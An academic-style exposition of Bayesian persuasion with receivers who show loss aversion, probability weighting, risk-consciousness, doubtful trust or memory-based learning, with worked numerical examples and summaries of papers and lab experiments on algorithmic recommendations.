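A shopper who knows the signalling rule, updates by Bayes' rule and makes no mistakes in choosing can still turn down a purchase that has the higher expected utility. She may mind losing ten dollars more than she would enjoy gaining ten, or weigh a 1% risk as if it were 4%. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is the best-known model of such preferences.

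### The running example with losses

Prospect theory still adds up weighted values, as expected utility does, but it replaces both the utilities and the probabilities. An outcome x counts as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and its value is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and −λ(−x)^0.88 for a loss

The factor λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate in 1992, from the choices of 25 graduate students, was 2.25, so a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. An outcome with probability p then gets the weight

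w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These curves overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5% and a 99% chance gets 91%, so the last step to certainty adds about as much weight as going from 50% to 66%. The shopper still knows the true probabilities and only weights them differently.

In the running example, a mistake gives the receiver 0, so nobody loses anything. To add losses, suppose choosing X gains 1 if the state is X and loses 1 if it is Y, while refusing gives 0. An expected-utility receiver behaves as before, because at a posterior of ν, choosing X is still worth 2ν − 1 more than the alternative.

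With loss aversion alone, the receiver chooses X when ν is at least 2.25(1 − ν), so her acceptance threshold is 2.25/3.25, or 0.692. The exponent 0.88 has no effect here because 1 to any power is 1. The sender can then succeed in 0.4/0.692 = 58% of cases.

Probability weighting raises the threshold further. At a posterior of 0.692, the chance of winning gets a weight of 0.53 and the chance of losing gets 0.33. Choosing X is worth 0.53 − 2.25 × 0.33 ≈ −0.22 to her, so she refuses. She becomes indifferent at a posterior of 0.788, where the weight on winning (0.598) is 2.25 times the weight on losing (0.266). The sender's best success rate is then 0.4/0.788, or 51%.

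| Receiver | Acceptance threshold | How often R is sent in Y | How often she chooses X | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| Probability weighting only | 0.53 | 59% | 76% | 64% |
| Loss aversion only | 0.69 | 30% | 58% | 82% |
| Both | 0.79 | 18% | 51% | 89% |

Probability weighting has little effect on its own because it gives the two outcomes almost the same weight when they are about equally likely. Loss aversion moves the threshold to a point where winning is likely and losing is unlikely, and there the weighting shrinks the probability of winning and inflates the probability of losing.

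A designer does poorly by targeting the median receiver. Suppose shoppers differ only in λ, half of them have a λ above 2.25, and the retailer leaves the posterior at exactly 0.692. Only half of the shoppers who see R will buy, so he sells 29% of the time, less than the 40% he would get by revealing the state. He could also offer a returns policy. Refunding half the loss lowers the threshold of a shopper with loss aversion alone from 0.69 to 0.55, which raises the retailer's maximum sales from 58% to 73%, before the cost of the refunds.

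### The reference point drives the result

The threshold of 0.79 depends on the shopper treating a refusal as neutral. Prospect theory does not specify the reference point, and other reference points give very different results.

Under the original payoffs, the shopper gets 1 for matching the state and 0 for a mistake. If she measures outcomes from 0, both options offer only gains, and she compares the weight of ν with the weight of 1 − ν. The more likely outcome always gets the larger weight, so her threshold is 0.5 whatever λ and γ are. If she assumes she will be right and measures from 1, both options offer only losses and λ multiplies both sides, so the threshold is still 0.5. In either case the retailer gets his 80%.

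In the version with losses, suppose the product is already in her basket and she measures gains and losses from what keeping it would bring. Taking it out is now the gamble, which gains her 1 if the product is bad and loses her 1 if it is good. With loss aversion and weighting as before, she takes it out only if she is more than 79% sure it is bad, so her threshold for keeping it is a 0.21 probability that it is good. The prior of 0.4 is already above that, so the retailer sells every time without telling her anything, and she is right 40% of the time. Changing only her reference point raises his best sales rate from 51% to 100%.

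### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

Advice from an AI system may set the reference point. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies a well-meaning designer whose algorithm recommends either a safe or a risky action. In the main example, a judge can jail a defendant (safe) or release him (risky), and she has courtroom evidence that the algorithm lacks. She compares each outcome with what would have happened had she followed the recommendation, and counts any loss relative to that benchmark λ times.

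If the judge follows the recommendation, she has neither a gain nor a loss. If she overrules it, she gains when it was wrong and loses when it was right. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ − 1 times the ordinary cost to any mistake she makes against the advice. Suppose λ is 2.25 and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Without a recommendation, she releases defendants whose risk of reoffending or failing to appear is up to 50%. That limit rises to 69% if the algorithm recommends release and falls to 31% if it recommends jail.

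In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the harm from loss aversion can be calculated. The judge's evidence and the algorithm's evidence are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and a release turns out badly if they add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends release when its own number is at most one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge who decides alone is wrong in 25% of cases. With the recommendation, an expected-utility judge is wrong in 12.5% and a loss-averse judge with λ = 2.25 in 14.3%. The loss-averse judge still benefits from the recommendation, but she defers to it too often and so ignores some of her own evidence. As λ grows, her error rate rises towards 25%, because she overrules the algorithm only when she is nearly certain that it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some other settings any recommendation policy leads to worse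 decisions than no recommendation.

One remedy is for the algorithm to make fewer recommendations. If the judge is reluctant to overrule one of the two recommendations but not the other, the algorithm should give the first less often, at least when the reluctance is mild and some regularity conditions hold. The algorithm can also sometimes answer "don't know". In the example, it could recommend release when its number is in the lowest third, jail when it is in the highest third, and nothing in between. The expected-utility judge's error rate then falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, because three messages carry more information than two. The loss-averse judge's rate falls from 14.3% to 9.2%. She gains more because in a third of cases she no longer has a recommendation to defer to.

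A risk score can imply a recommendation, as when a doctor reads a high score as an instruction to order a test. The designer may then do better to hide some scores. In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two random numbers. If all mistakes are equally bad and the doctor always sees the score, an expected-utility doctor is wrong in 33.3% of cases and a loss-averse doctor with λ = 2.25 is wrong in 36.9%. If the algorithm instead hides every score between 37.5% and 62.5%, and a hidden score implies no recommendation, the loss-averse doctor's error rate falls to 34.4% and the expected-utility doctor's rises to 33.9%.

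A self-interested sender could exploit the same preference. If the word "buy" makes buying the reference point, a shopper with λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting has a threshold of 0.31, which is below the prior. The retailer can then print "buy" on everything, and she will buy every time even though she knows the label is uninformative.

McLaughlin and Spiess report no experiment of their own but cite a 2023 study by Alex Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. Loss aversion is one possible reason. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest another, that a judge may fear the backlash if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he commits a crime. This fear would lead to the same choices as loss aversion, but a court could reduce it by changing how it reviews such cases. A fixed burden on every deviation, such as extra paperwork, would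 be easier to distinguish from loss aversion because it could make a judge follow advice that she knows to be wrong, which never happens if the penalty applies only to mistakes.

In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) fitted models of this kind to people's decisions about whether to adopt an AI model's recommendation. They divided each decision into valuing the options and selecting one, and searched a family of models for the combination that best predicted the decisions. They found that people tend to distort the level of confidence when they value the options, and that people's own judgement and confidence affect both steps. The distortion may be a decision weight in the sense of prospect theory, but a user who doubts that a stated confidence of 90% means 90% could make the same choices.

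### When weighting changes nothing

Overweighting rare outcomes does not always affect what people do. *Strategic Communication Between Prospect Theoretic Agents over a Gaussian Test Channel* (Nadendla, Akyol and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which both the sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, are humans who weight probabilities. Alice knows a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. She encodes it as a signal, the channel adds normally distributed noise, and Bob estimates the number from what he receives. Alice chooses her encoding first, knowing how Bob will respond, and a power limit caps the average square of her signal. Both want to minimise the average squared error of Bob's estimate, but each calculates that average with their own probability weights.

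For continuous outcomes, Nadendla and colleagues use a formula that Rieger and Wang derived in 2008. It raises the probability density to a power α between 0 and 1 and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. A smaller α gives rare outcomes more weight.

A normal density raised to the power α is still normal, with the same mean and its variance divided by α. Bob's best estimate under squared error is the mean of his distribution, so the weighting does not change it. The average error Alice perceives is the true average error divided by her own α, so the same encoding minimises both. She uses all the power she is allowed, as an unbiased sender would.

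The weighting does affect how satisfied they are. If the source variance, noise variance and power limit are all 1, the average squared error is 0.5. To someone with α = 0.5, this error feels like 1, and Alice would need three times the power to reduce the felt error to 0.5.

An AI sender can have α = 1, whatever the user's α is. The result therefore suggests that its designer can ignore the user's weighting when choosing how to encode information, provided that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. Suppose instead that each unit of underestimation is three times as bad for Bob as a unit of overestimation. His best estimate is then the 75th percentile of his weighted distribution. This is 0.67 standard deviations above the centre if α is 1 and 0.95 if α is 0.5, so the weighting now changes what he does. The running example with losses has the same kind of asymmetry. With λ = 2.25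 and α = 0.61, Rieger and Wang's formula also gives a threshold of 0.79.

The model also leaves out loss aversion and allows Alice only linear encodings. It gives both parties the same aim, so it doesn't cover a sender who profits from the receiver's mistakes. For future work, Nadendla and colleagues suggest more general encodings, other value functions and channels in which α does affect the strategies.

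### Why one signal per action can fail

In the running example, loss aversion and probability weighting only move the threshold, so the sender still needs only one signal for each action. Some attitudes to risk split the acceptable beliefs into separate regions, and the sender may then need more than one signal for the same action.

Suppose a booking system knows whether the wait for a service will be one hour or three, and the two are equally likely. A customer values joining the queue at minus the mean wait minus twice its standard deviation, and going elsewhere is worth −3.2 to her. If the system tells her the wait, joining is worth −1 when it is one hour and −3 when it is three, so she joins either way. If the system instead says only "please join" in both cases, the mean wait is two hours and the standard deviation is one, so joining is worth −4 and she goes elsewhere.

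More generally, she joins if the probability of the long wait is below 24% or above 99.7%, and leaves in between. Her choice depends only on her posterior, so the sender can still graph his payoff against it and use the concave envelope. But he cannot then merge the signals that lead her to join, because a mixture of two beliefs at which she joins may be one at which she leaves.

Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, develop a general theory of such receivers. They call a receiver *risk-conscious* if her valuation of an action need not be linear in her beliefs. A receiver with ordinary risk aversion values a second thousand dollars less than the first, but she still weights each utility by its probability. Her valuation is therefore linear in her beliefs, and the sender can safely merge signals for her. Receivers who follow the 1992 version of prospect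 theory are risk-conscious, so merging signals can fail for them when there are more states or outcomes than in the running example.

Their opening example has four equally likely states, and the receiver acts only if she assigns a probability of at least two thirds to a single one of the first three. The sender uses three signals, one for each of these states, and picks one of the three at random when the fourth state occurs. After any signal, the receiver is 75% sure of the state it stands for, so she always acts. She would act 75% of the time under full disclosure, 37.5% under the best rule with only two signals, and never if the sender stayed silent. An expected-utility receiver who would refuse an action without a signal cannot be led to take that action every time, whatever rule the sender uses.

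Someone who maximises expected utility can also behave this way if the action leads to a further choice. For example, a patient may have to agree to treatment and then pick one of three drugs, each for a different infection. Agreeing is worthwhile only if she is fairly sure which drug she needs, so a recommendation just to accept treatment may not persuade her, even though a more specific one would.

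Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that the sender never needs more signals to induce an action than there are states. They get a sharper result when the receiver can only accept or refuse, the sender always wants her to accept, and mixing two beliefs at which she refuses never produces one at which she accepts. The sender then needs only signals that reveal the state or leave the receiver unsure between two states.

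They apply this to a queue that customers cannot see. Serving one customer takes one unit of time on average, and a new customer joins if the mean of her wait plus 2.5 times its standard deviation is at most 7.5. If the operator reveals the queue length, she joins only when there are at most two people ahead of her. The best signalling rule also gets her to join when there are three and sometimes four. It uses four different signals to join and one to leave.

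| Signal | What the customer believes about the queue | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | Nobody (76%) or four people (24%) | 1.97 |
| Join 2 | Nobody (59%) or three people (41%) | 2.24 |
| Join 3 | One person (64%) or three people (36%) | 2.72 |
| Join 4 | Two people (93%) or three people (7%) | 3.07 |
| Leave | Four people (76%) or five people (24%) | 5.24 |

Each of the four signals to join leaves the customer indifferent between joining and leaving, because the signals with a longer mean wait leave her with less uncertainty. If the operator merged the four signals, the mean wait would be their average, but not knowing which of the four applied would add to her uncertainty, and she would leave. The operator can simply announce the mean wait for each signal instead of using abstract labels.

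A sender who shares the receiver's aims may also have to tell her more than which action is best. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), whose work Anunrojwong and colleagues discuss, found that such a sender need only recommend an action if the receiver's valuation of each action is concave in her beliefs. The queueing customers' valuation of joining is convex, so a well-meaning operator should tell a customer how long she will wait even if she would join anyway, because knowing makes the wait less unpleasant.

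### Judging an option by its worst outcomes

Some people care mainly about how badly things could go. *Conditional value at risk*, a standard measure of this in finance, is the average payoff over the worst share r of outcomes, so r = 1 gives the ordinary average and a small r gives something close to the worst case.

In the running example with losses, a receiver who judges by the worst half of outcomes needs a posterior of 0.75 to accept, because the worst half then contains equal parts wins and losses and averages 0, the same as refusing. If the receiver judges by the worst fraction r of outcomes, the threshold is 1 − r/2. The sender's best success rate is 53% for r = 0.5 and 42% for r = 0.1, the latter barely more than from revealing the state.

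Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, proves that with two states and two actions, the beliefs at which this receiver accepts an action form a single interval, so one signal per action is enough in the running example. The queueing example also cannot arise with this receiver, because a customer who would accept a known three-hour wait would also accept an uncertain wait of one or three hours, which can be no longer.

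With three states, merging can fail. Suppose a product is worth 4 to a shopper if it is excellent, 1 if it is adequate and −2 if it is bad, and not buying is worth 0. She judges a purchase by the average of its worst half of outcomes. One tag means that the product is bad with probability 15% and otherwise adequate. The worst half then contains 15 percentage points of bad products and 35 of adequate ones, which average 0.1, so she buys. Another tag means that the product is bad with probability 30% and otherwise excellent. The worst half then contains 30 percentage points of bad products and 20 of excellent ones, which average 0.4, so she buys again.

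If the retailer merges the two tags and they are equally common, the product is bad with probability 22.5%, adequate with 42.5% and excellent with 35%. The worst half then consists of 22.5 percentage points of bad products and 27.5 of adequate ones. Its average is −0.35, so she refuses. Under the second tag, the worst half included some excellent products, which made up for the bad ones, but after the merger adequate products replace those excellent ones.

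Chen labels each signal with both the recommended action and the payoff at the edge of the bad tail. In this example the edge is at "adequate" for the first tag and at "excellent" for the second, so the two tags must stay separate. Merging two signals is safe if they share both the action and the edge. For a given edge, the receiver's valuation of an action is linear in her beliefs, and her actual valuation is the largest of these linear functions across all edges. If one function is at least as large as all the others at two beliefs, the same holds at any mixture of those beliefs, so the recommended action is still best after the merge.

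A linear program can then find the optimal rule, as it can for an expected-utility receiver. With ten states and two actions, there are at most 20 kinds of signal, and the program has at most 200 variables and 410 constraints, not counting the requirement that no variable be negative. The same method works for any attitude to risk that can be written as the largest of a listed set of linear functions. It can fail when there are too many functions to list and only a compact rule describes them. Chen proves that finding the best signalling rule is NP-hard in that case, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

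The conference abstract of *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* lists automated alerts, financial advice and safety-critical decisions made with AI assistance as possible uses. The sender in the model knows the receiver's r exactly, which a designer in these fields would not. In the running example, a sender who thinks r is 0.5 leaves the posterior after R at 0.75. If r is actually 0.4, the receiver needs a posterior of 0.8 and never chooses X. Chen also warns that a sender who does know a receiver's attitude to risk could use it to steer her while hiding unfavourable tail events.

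## People who doubt the system

The receivers discussed so far all believe that the sender follows the announced signalling rule. A shopper can update perfectly, have ordinary preferences and never click the wrong button, yet still doubt that the retailer tags products the way he says. People call this a lack of trust, but they use the same term for a general reluctance to follow a machine's suggestions, which calls for a different response from the designer.

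### Trust as a belief

Let t be the probability the shopper gives to the retailer following his announced rule. Otherwise, she thinks, he puts R on everything. The announced rule always sends R in state X and sends it in state Y with probability q. She therefore expects R in state Y with probability tq + (1 − t), and her belief after R is

felt P(X | R) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(tq + 1 − t))

She chooses X if this is at least 0.5, so tq + 1 − t can be at most 2/3. Solving for q gives

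q ≤ 1 − 1/(3t)

At t = 0.8, the limit is about 58%. A retailer who does follow his rule then sends R in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.583 = 75% of cases, and she chooses X every time she sees R. Below t = 1/3, even full disclosure doesn't persuade her to choose X, because she expects R to appear on more bad products than good ones.

| Her belief t that he follows the rule | Highest q at which she follows R | How often she chooses X | How often she is right |
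|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 78% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Below 1/3 | None | 0% | 60% |

The last two columns assume that the retailer is honest about his rule. If he is, her doubt helps her as long as t is at least 1/3, because he has to give her better evidence. If the doubt is justified, it does not help her on average. Suppose one retailer in five puts R on everything, and shoppers cannot tell which ones do. At t = 0.8, shoppers are right 65% of the time with the honest retailers and 40% with the cheats, which averages 60%, the same as with no tags. The honest retailers sell 75% of the time and the cheats 100%.

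A retailer that ignores shoppers' doubt can lose all its sales. For example, under the baseline rule with q = 2/3, a shopper with t = 0.99 has a felt belief of 0.499 after R and does not buy.

This shopper still maximises expected utility. She is uncertain about both the product and which rule produced the tag, and she applies Bayes' rule to both. Anything that bears on the retailer's honesty, such as an audit, a legal penalty or a lie she has caught him in, should change t. An audit that raises t from 0.8 to 1 increases an honest retailer's sales by five percentage points, and one that raises it from 0.5 to 1 increases them by 20.

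### Trust as a state of mind

Now suppose the shopper follows the tag with probability c, whatever the announced rule, and otherwise chooses Y, as she would have done without a tag. Her c might depend on her mood, the look of the website or a news story about another company. The retailer's best rule is to put R on everything. With c = 0.75, he sells 75% of the time, as he does with the shopper whose t = 0.8, but this shopper is right only 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the other.

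No value of t can describe her. She buys three quarters of the time when she sees a tag she knows is uninformative, and she would still turn down a quarter of the good products if the retailer revealed the state. Real people probably fall between the two cases, with feelings that affect how they respond to evidence but do not replace it.

Changing the strength of the evidence can help tell the two kinds of trust apart. If q falls from 67% to 55%, the shopper with t = 0.8 goes from never following R to always following it, while the shopper with a fixed c follows it as often as before. Another test is to have the retailer warn a shopper against some of the products she would buy without any tag. A cheat who wants to sell everything would never issue such a warning, so a shopper who doubts the retailer's honesty should believe it at any t above zero. A shopper who complies only some of the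 time will ignore some of the warnings.

An experimenter can also fix t by letting a lottery with known odds decide whether the rule applies. If participants believe the stated odds and a friendlier interface still changes what they do, the change cannot come from t. Paying them for accurate estimates of how often the tag is false would show whether they believe the odds. Sales figures alone cannot separate the two kinds of trust, and people who underuse AI advice may lack either kind.

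Doubt about the rule can also look like conservatism. A doubting shopper with t = 0.8 starts to follow R when the announced rule implies a posterior of 0.533, as does a conservative shopper with χ = 0.25. A rarely awarded tag would tell the two shoppers apart. Suppose one announced rule puts a gold badge on all good products and 10% of bad ones, and another puts it on 10% of good products and 1% of bad ones. Both imply a posterior of 0.87 after a gold badge, so the conservative shopper has a belief of 0.75 under either rule and buys. If a cheat would put the badge on everything, the doubting shopper's belief is 0.70 under the first rule but only 0.47 under the second, because a badge that honest retailers rarely award is more likely to come from a cheat. The doubting shopper's felt belief therefore depends on more than the Bayesian posterior, which puts her outside de Clippel and Zhang's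 class of systematic distortions.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) instead treats trustworthiness as a property of the platform. Under its definition, a platform's algorithm is trustworthy if users gain nothing by gaming it and receive at least a set average payoff.

### When an indifferent receiver does not side with the sender

At the limits in the table, the shopper is exactly indifferent after R. It seems optimistic to assume that someone who suspects the retailer will settle a tie in his favour. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who expects an indifferent receiver to do whatever is worst for the sender. They prove that he can still get as close as he likes to his payoff with a friendly receiver, but often cannot reach it exactly. As before, a small safety margin is enough. In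 the running example with t = 0.8, a q of 57% gives the retailer a payoff of 74%.

Deori and Kulkarni's proof covers any number of equally likely states. The receiver tries to name the true state, and she knows the signalling rule and believes it. After a signal, she names a state only if the signal is at least as likely in that state as in any other. Summed over all signals, this means she names each state at least as often when it is true as when any other given state is true. Deori and Kulkarni call these conditions *trust constraints*, although the receiver has nothing to doubt in this model. They also prove the converse, that every pattern of guesses satisfying the constraints can arise from some signalling rule and a best response to it. The sender's payoff can therefore be computed with a linear program, without a search through signalling rules.

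Deori and Kulkarni's opening example is a social-media influencer who earns money when followers buy through her links, but loses credibility if her reviews mislead too often. Suppose poor, average and good products are equally common. She gains 1 whenever followers take a poor product for average or an average one for good, and loses something from any other mistake. The trust constraints let her pass off poor products as average only as often as followers recognise average products as average. Each time she passes off an average product as good, she therefore gives up a chance to pass off a poor one as average. She can mislead followers about at most one product in three, and they identify the rest correctly. Deori and Kulkarni prove more generally that when all the sender's possible gains are equal, every optimal rule hides the same amount of information.

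The small margin for ties helps only a sender who knows the receiver well. Suppose the retailer thinks t is 0.8 and sets q at 57%. If t is actually 0.75, the highest workable q is 55.6%, so he sells nothing.

### Varying commitment in the laboratory

In a 2022 *Econometrica* experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, the participants knew the probability that the sender's announced rule applied. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever she guessed red. Before the sender knew the colour, he announced a rule to the receiver that gave the probabilities of sending "red", "blue" or no message for each colour of ball. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise these probabilities. The message came from the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending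 on the session, and otherwise from the secret revision.

This probability acts as t, because a self-interested sender who can revise in secret will always say "red". Fréchette and colleagues mention that one can also read it as the chance that the sender is not an opportunist. With a prior of 1/3, the lowest workable t is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so messages should convey nothing when the announced rule applies 20% of the time. At 80%, the sender's announced rule should call 3/8 of blue balls "red", compared with half under full commitment. His secret revisions then bring the overall share back to half.

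In half of the sessions, senders could name the true colour or stay silent, but they could not lie. Commitment should then have the opposite effect and reduce what the receiver learns. A sender who cannot commit should end up disclosing everything, like the retailer with proof of quality. A fully committed sender can hide some of the bad news by also hiding the good. He promises to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes red and blue equally likely after silence.

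The experiment involved 384 New York University undergraduates. Each kept the same role for 25 rounds, with a new random partner each round, and the analysis uses the last ten rounds. Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian would make given the sender's rule. The correlation is 1 if the sender reveals everything and 0 if he reveals nothing useful.

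| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders cannot lie: predicted | Senders cannot lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the two columns of observations in opposite directions, as predicted. This is good evidence for the theory, because a general tendency to be more or less open would have moved both the same way. Senders also went back on their announcements when they gained by it. In the sessions with 80% commitment, the correlation was 0.43 for announced rules and 0.02 for secret revisions when senders could lie. When they could not lie, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.99.

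Receivers discounted the announced rule when it probably did not apply. Under full commitment, they guessed red after the message "red" 40 percentage points more often if the rule implied a posterior above one half than if it implied one below. At 20% commitment, the difference was six points. For silence in the sessions without lying, the differences were 56 and 14 points. Participants therefore treated the stated probability broadly as the belief version of trust requires. However, a shopper has to work out t herself, and the experiment does not test how well people do that.

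The receivers were not ideal Bayesians. Their average response rose gradually with the posterior, like the S-shaped curves in Tang and Ho's data. But Fréchette and colleagues found that most individuals behaved consistently with a personal threshold, guessing red above it and blue below. Averaging people with different thresholds produced the gradual slope, a possibility that Feng and colleagues raised.

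### Senders who ignore their own commitment

The predictions failed most clearly under full commitment, where being able to lie should make no difference because both versions of the game allow the same outcome. The observed correlation was instead 0.77 when senders could not lie and 0.34 when they could.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, in which a sender behaves as if he had no commitment. They used an algorithm to group similar strategies from the sessions with 80% commitment. When lying was possible, 30% of strategies were close to saying "red" for every ball in both the announced rule and the revision. When lying was impossible, 33% announced red balls and stayed silent about blue ones in both stages, which revealed almost everything. The same mistake therefore reduces the information sent when lying is possible and increases it when lying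 is impossible. An aversion to lying would have increased the information sent when lying was possible.

The experiment does not show why senders made this mistake. They may have misunderstood commitment, misjudged how receivers would react, or copied what they planned to do in the revision stage. The commitment stage was also harder, because it required a plan for both colours.

Receivers' behaviour can explain only a small part of the gap. Given how receivers responded, the most profitable rules would have had correlations of 0.60 when senders could lie and 0.75 when they could not. That difference of 0.15 is 35% of the observed gap. A structural model that combines the main groups of sender strategies with quantal response on both sides reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap. In this model, receivers have a β of 1.68 when senders could lie and 1.28 when they could not, in units where a correct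 guess is worth 1. Someone with a β of 1.68 who was certain that the ball was red would still guess blue 16% of the time. Part of this apparent error probably comes from the differences in personal thresholds.

Fréchette and colleagues see the gap as a new argument for making it harder for senders to misreport, since receivers learned much more when senders could not lie. The argument is weaker for a company that uses software to optimise its signals, because such a sender would take its own commitment into account. It would choose the rules with correlations of 0.60 and 0.75 against the receivers in this experiment. A ban on lying would therefore still help receivers, but by much less than in the raw data.

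A ban on false statements matters more when trust is low. In the running example, a shopper with t below 1/3 ignores even an honest tag. If the retailer had proof of quality that nobody could fake, he could sell her every good product, however little she trusted him.

### Trust that depends on past regret

A driver who uses a navigation app may not know its signalling rule and may judge the app by how its past advice turned out. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling*, model a large population of such drivers. Several parallel routes lead to one destination, and travel times depend on traffic and on a state, such as an accident, that only the planner observes. The planner sends each driver a private route recommendation. The signalling rule is *obedient* if each route, when recommended, is on average at least as fast as the others,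 provided that everyone else follows their recommendations.

After each trip, all drivers learn the travel times. The model then calculates u, how much longer the recommended routes took than the alternatives, averaged over all drivers. Let m be the average of u over all past rounds, together with an arbitrary starting value. The share of drivers who ignore the recommendation in the next round is

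θ = m / m_max if m is positive, and 0 otherwise

where m_max is a constant large enough to keep θ at or below 1. Those who ignore the recommendation spread over the other routes in fixed proportions. Zhu and Savla took the idea of pooling everyone's experience from review platforms such as Yelp.

They prove that under an obedient rule, traffic converges to the pattern the planner recommended, however much the drivers distrust him at the start. Part of the reason is that drivers who leave the recommended routes crowd the alternatives, which makes the recommendations look better in hindsight and discourages further disobedience. The result also holds if some drivers do not use the app and choose the best route given a forecast of what its users will do. The proof assumes parallel routes and travel times that are polynomial functions of traffic.

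This form of trust governs compliance and changes with results. It differs from a belief about the sender's honesty because a driver who has bad luck complies less even if she has no reason to think the planner broke his rule.

Averaging over all recommendations can also let a self-interested sender do better than he could with Bayesian receivers. Suppose shoppers judge the retailer's tags by the same formula, treating R as advice to buy and B as advice not to. Bad advice adds 1 to regret and good advice subtracts 1, so average regret is 1.2q − 1, which is negative for any q below 5/6. The retailer can therefore put R on almost 83% of bad products and keep every shopper's trust, because his accurate B tags offset the false R tags in the average. He sells about 90% of the time, and shoppers are right about half the time, compared with 60% without him. If shoppers rated only the advice to buy,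 average regret would turn positive at q = 2/3, the same limit as for a Bayesian.

### An experiment with route recommendations

Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested parts of the model on 33 undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Each participant came to the laboratory alone and chose among three routes on a computer 100 times. The screen showed forecast travel times for each of five possible states, a recommended route, and a rating out of 5 for past recommendations. After choosing, the participant saw the actual travel times and rated the recommendation, and this score fed into the rating shown in the next round. The software simulated the other drivers. The signalling rule was obedient, and in theory it cut total travel time by about 13% compared with having no recommendations.

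Each session began with a rating of 2.5. By the end of the last participant's session, the rating had risen to about 4.67, and participants had followed about 87% of all recommendations. Compliance rose almost linearly with the rating. Zhu and Savla projected from this trend that people would follow 99% of recommendations at a rating of 5 and none below about 0.9.

This is weak evidence that people learn to trust good advice. The experimenters had told participants to follow recommendations in proportion to the rating, so the straight line may only show that they followed instructions. Despite this instruction, 21 of the 33 said afterwards that they had followed the recommendation whenever the rating was above some level, 4.2 on average. Pay also did not depend on travel time. Participants received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $10 more for choosing routes in the same way as earlier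 participants had.

The rise in the rating is hard to interpret too. The slider for submitting a rating started at 5, and 24 of the participants left or set it there in at least half of their rounds. In the full data, Zhu and Savla found no good fit between the displayed rating and average regret, the quantity that drives trust in their model. They found a moderate relationship only after dropping rounds with ratings below 4 and rounds with average regret below 2.6 minutes (about half of the data). They wanted to exclude the effect of the starting rating and the rounds in which ratings varied widely. These cut-offs also gave the best fit of the combinations they report. The relationship was strong for five of the nine participants who gave fewer 5s.

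The displayed rating also indicated how crowded each route would be, because the forecasts assumed that other drivers followed their recommendations in proportion to it. Even a driver who fully believed the announced rule would want to know whether others followed their recommendations. The shopper doesn't have this problem, because a product is no worse if other people ignore its tag.

No participant faced a signalling rule that was bad to follow, so the experiment could not show whether bad advice makes people stop complying. For future experiments, Zhu and Savla suggest randomising the initial rating and the slider's starting position, and no longer telling participants how to choose.

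## People who learn from repeated signals

A shopper who has bought from the same retailer a hundred times doesn't much need his published error rates. She can remember how her purchases turned out after an R, and buy again if they usually went well. She can do this without a prior, likelihoods or an opinion about the retailer's honesty, so she may never form anything like a posterior.

### Deciding from remembered outcomes

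*Instance-based learning theory*, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere published in 2003, describes this kind of decision. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, build it into ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that includes a theory of memory. After each decision, the person stores a case made up of the situation (including the signal), the action she took and the outcome. When she faces a new decision, each stored case has an *activation*

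A = ln(Σ t^−0.5) + similarity + noise

where t is the time since each occasion on which the case occurred. Recent and frequent cases therefore have higher activation. The similarity term is 0 if the old situation matches the new one and negative if it does not. The weight of a case is exp(A), divided by the sum of exp(A) over all cases. The *blended value* of an action is the weighted average of its remembered outcomes, and the person takes the action with the highest blended value.

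Suppose a good purchase is worth 1 to the shopper, a bad one −1, and refusing 0. After an R, she remembers a good purchase one trip ago and bad ones four and nine trips ago. Without noise, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The blended value of buying is (1 − 1/2 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.09, so she buys although two of her three purchases were bad. A purchase after a B would have had little effect, because Cranford and colleagues set the similarity of two different signals at −2.5, which cuts a case's weight to 8% of what it would otherwise be.

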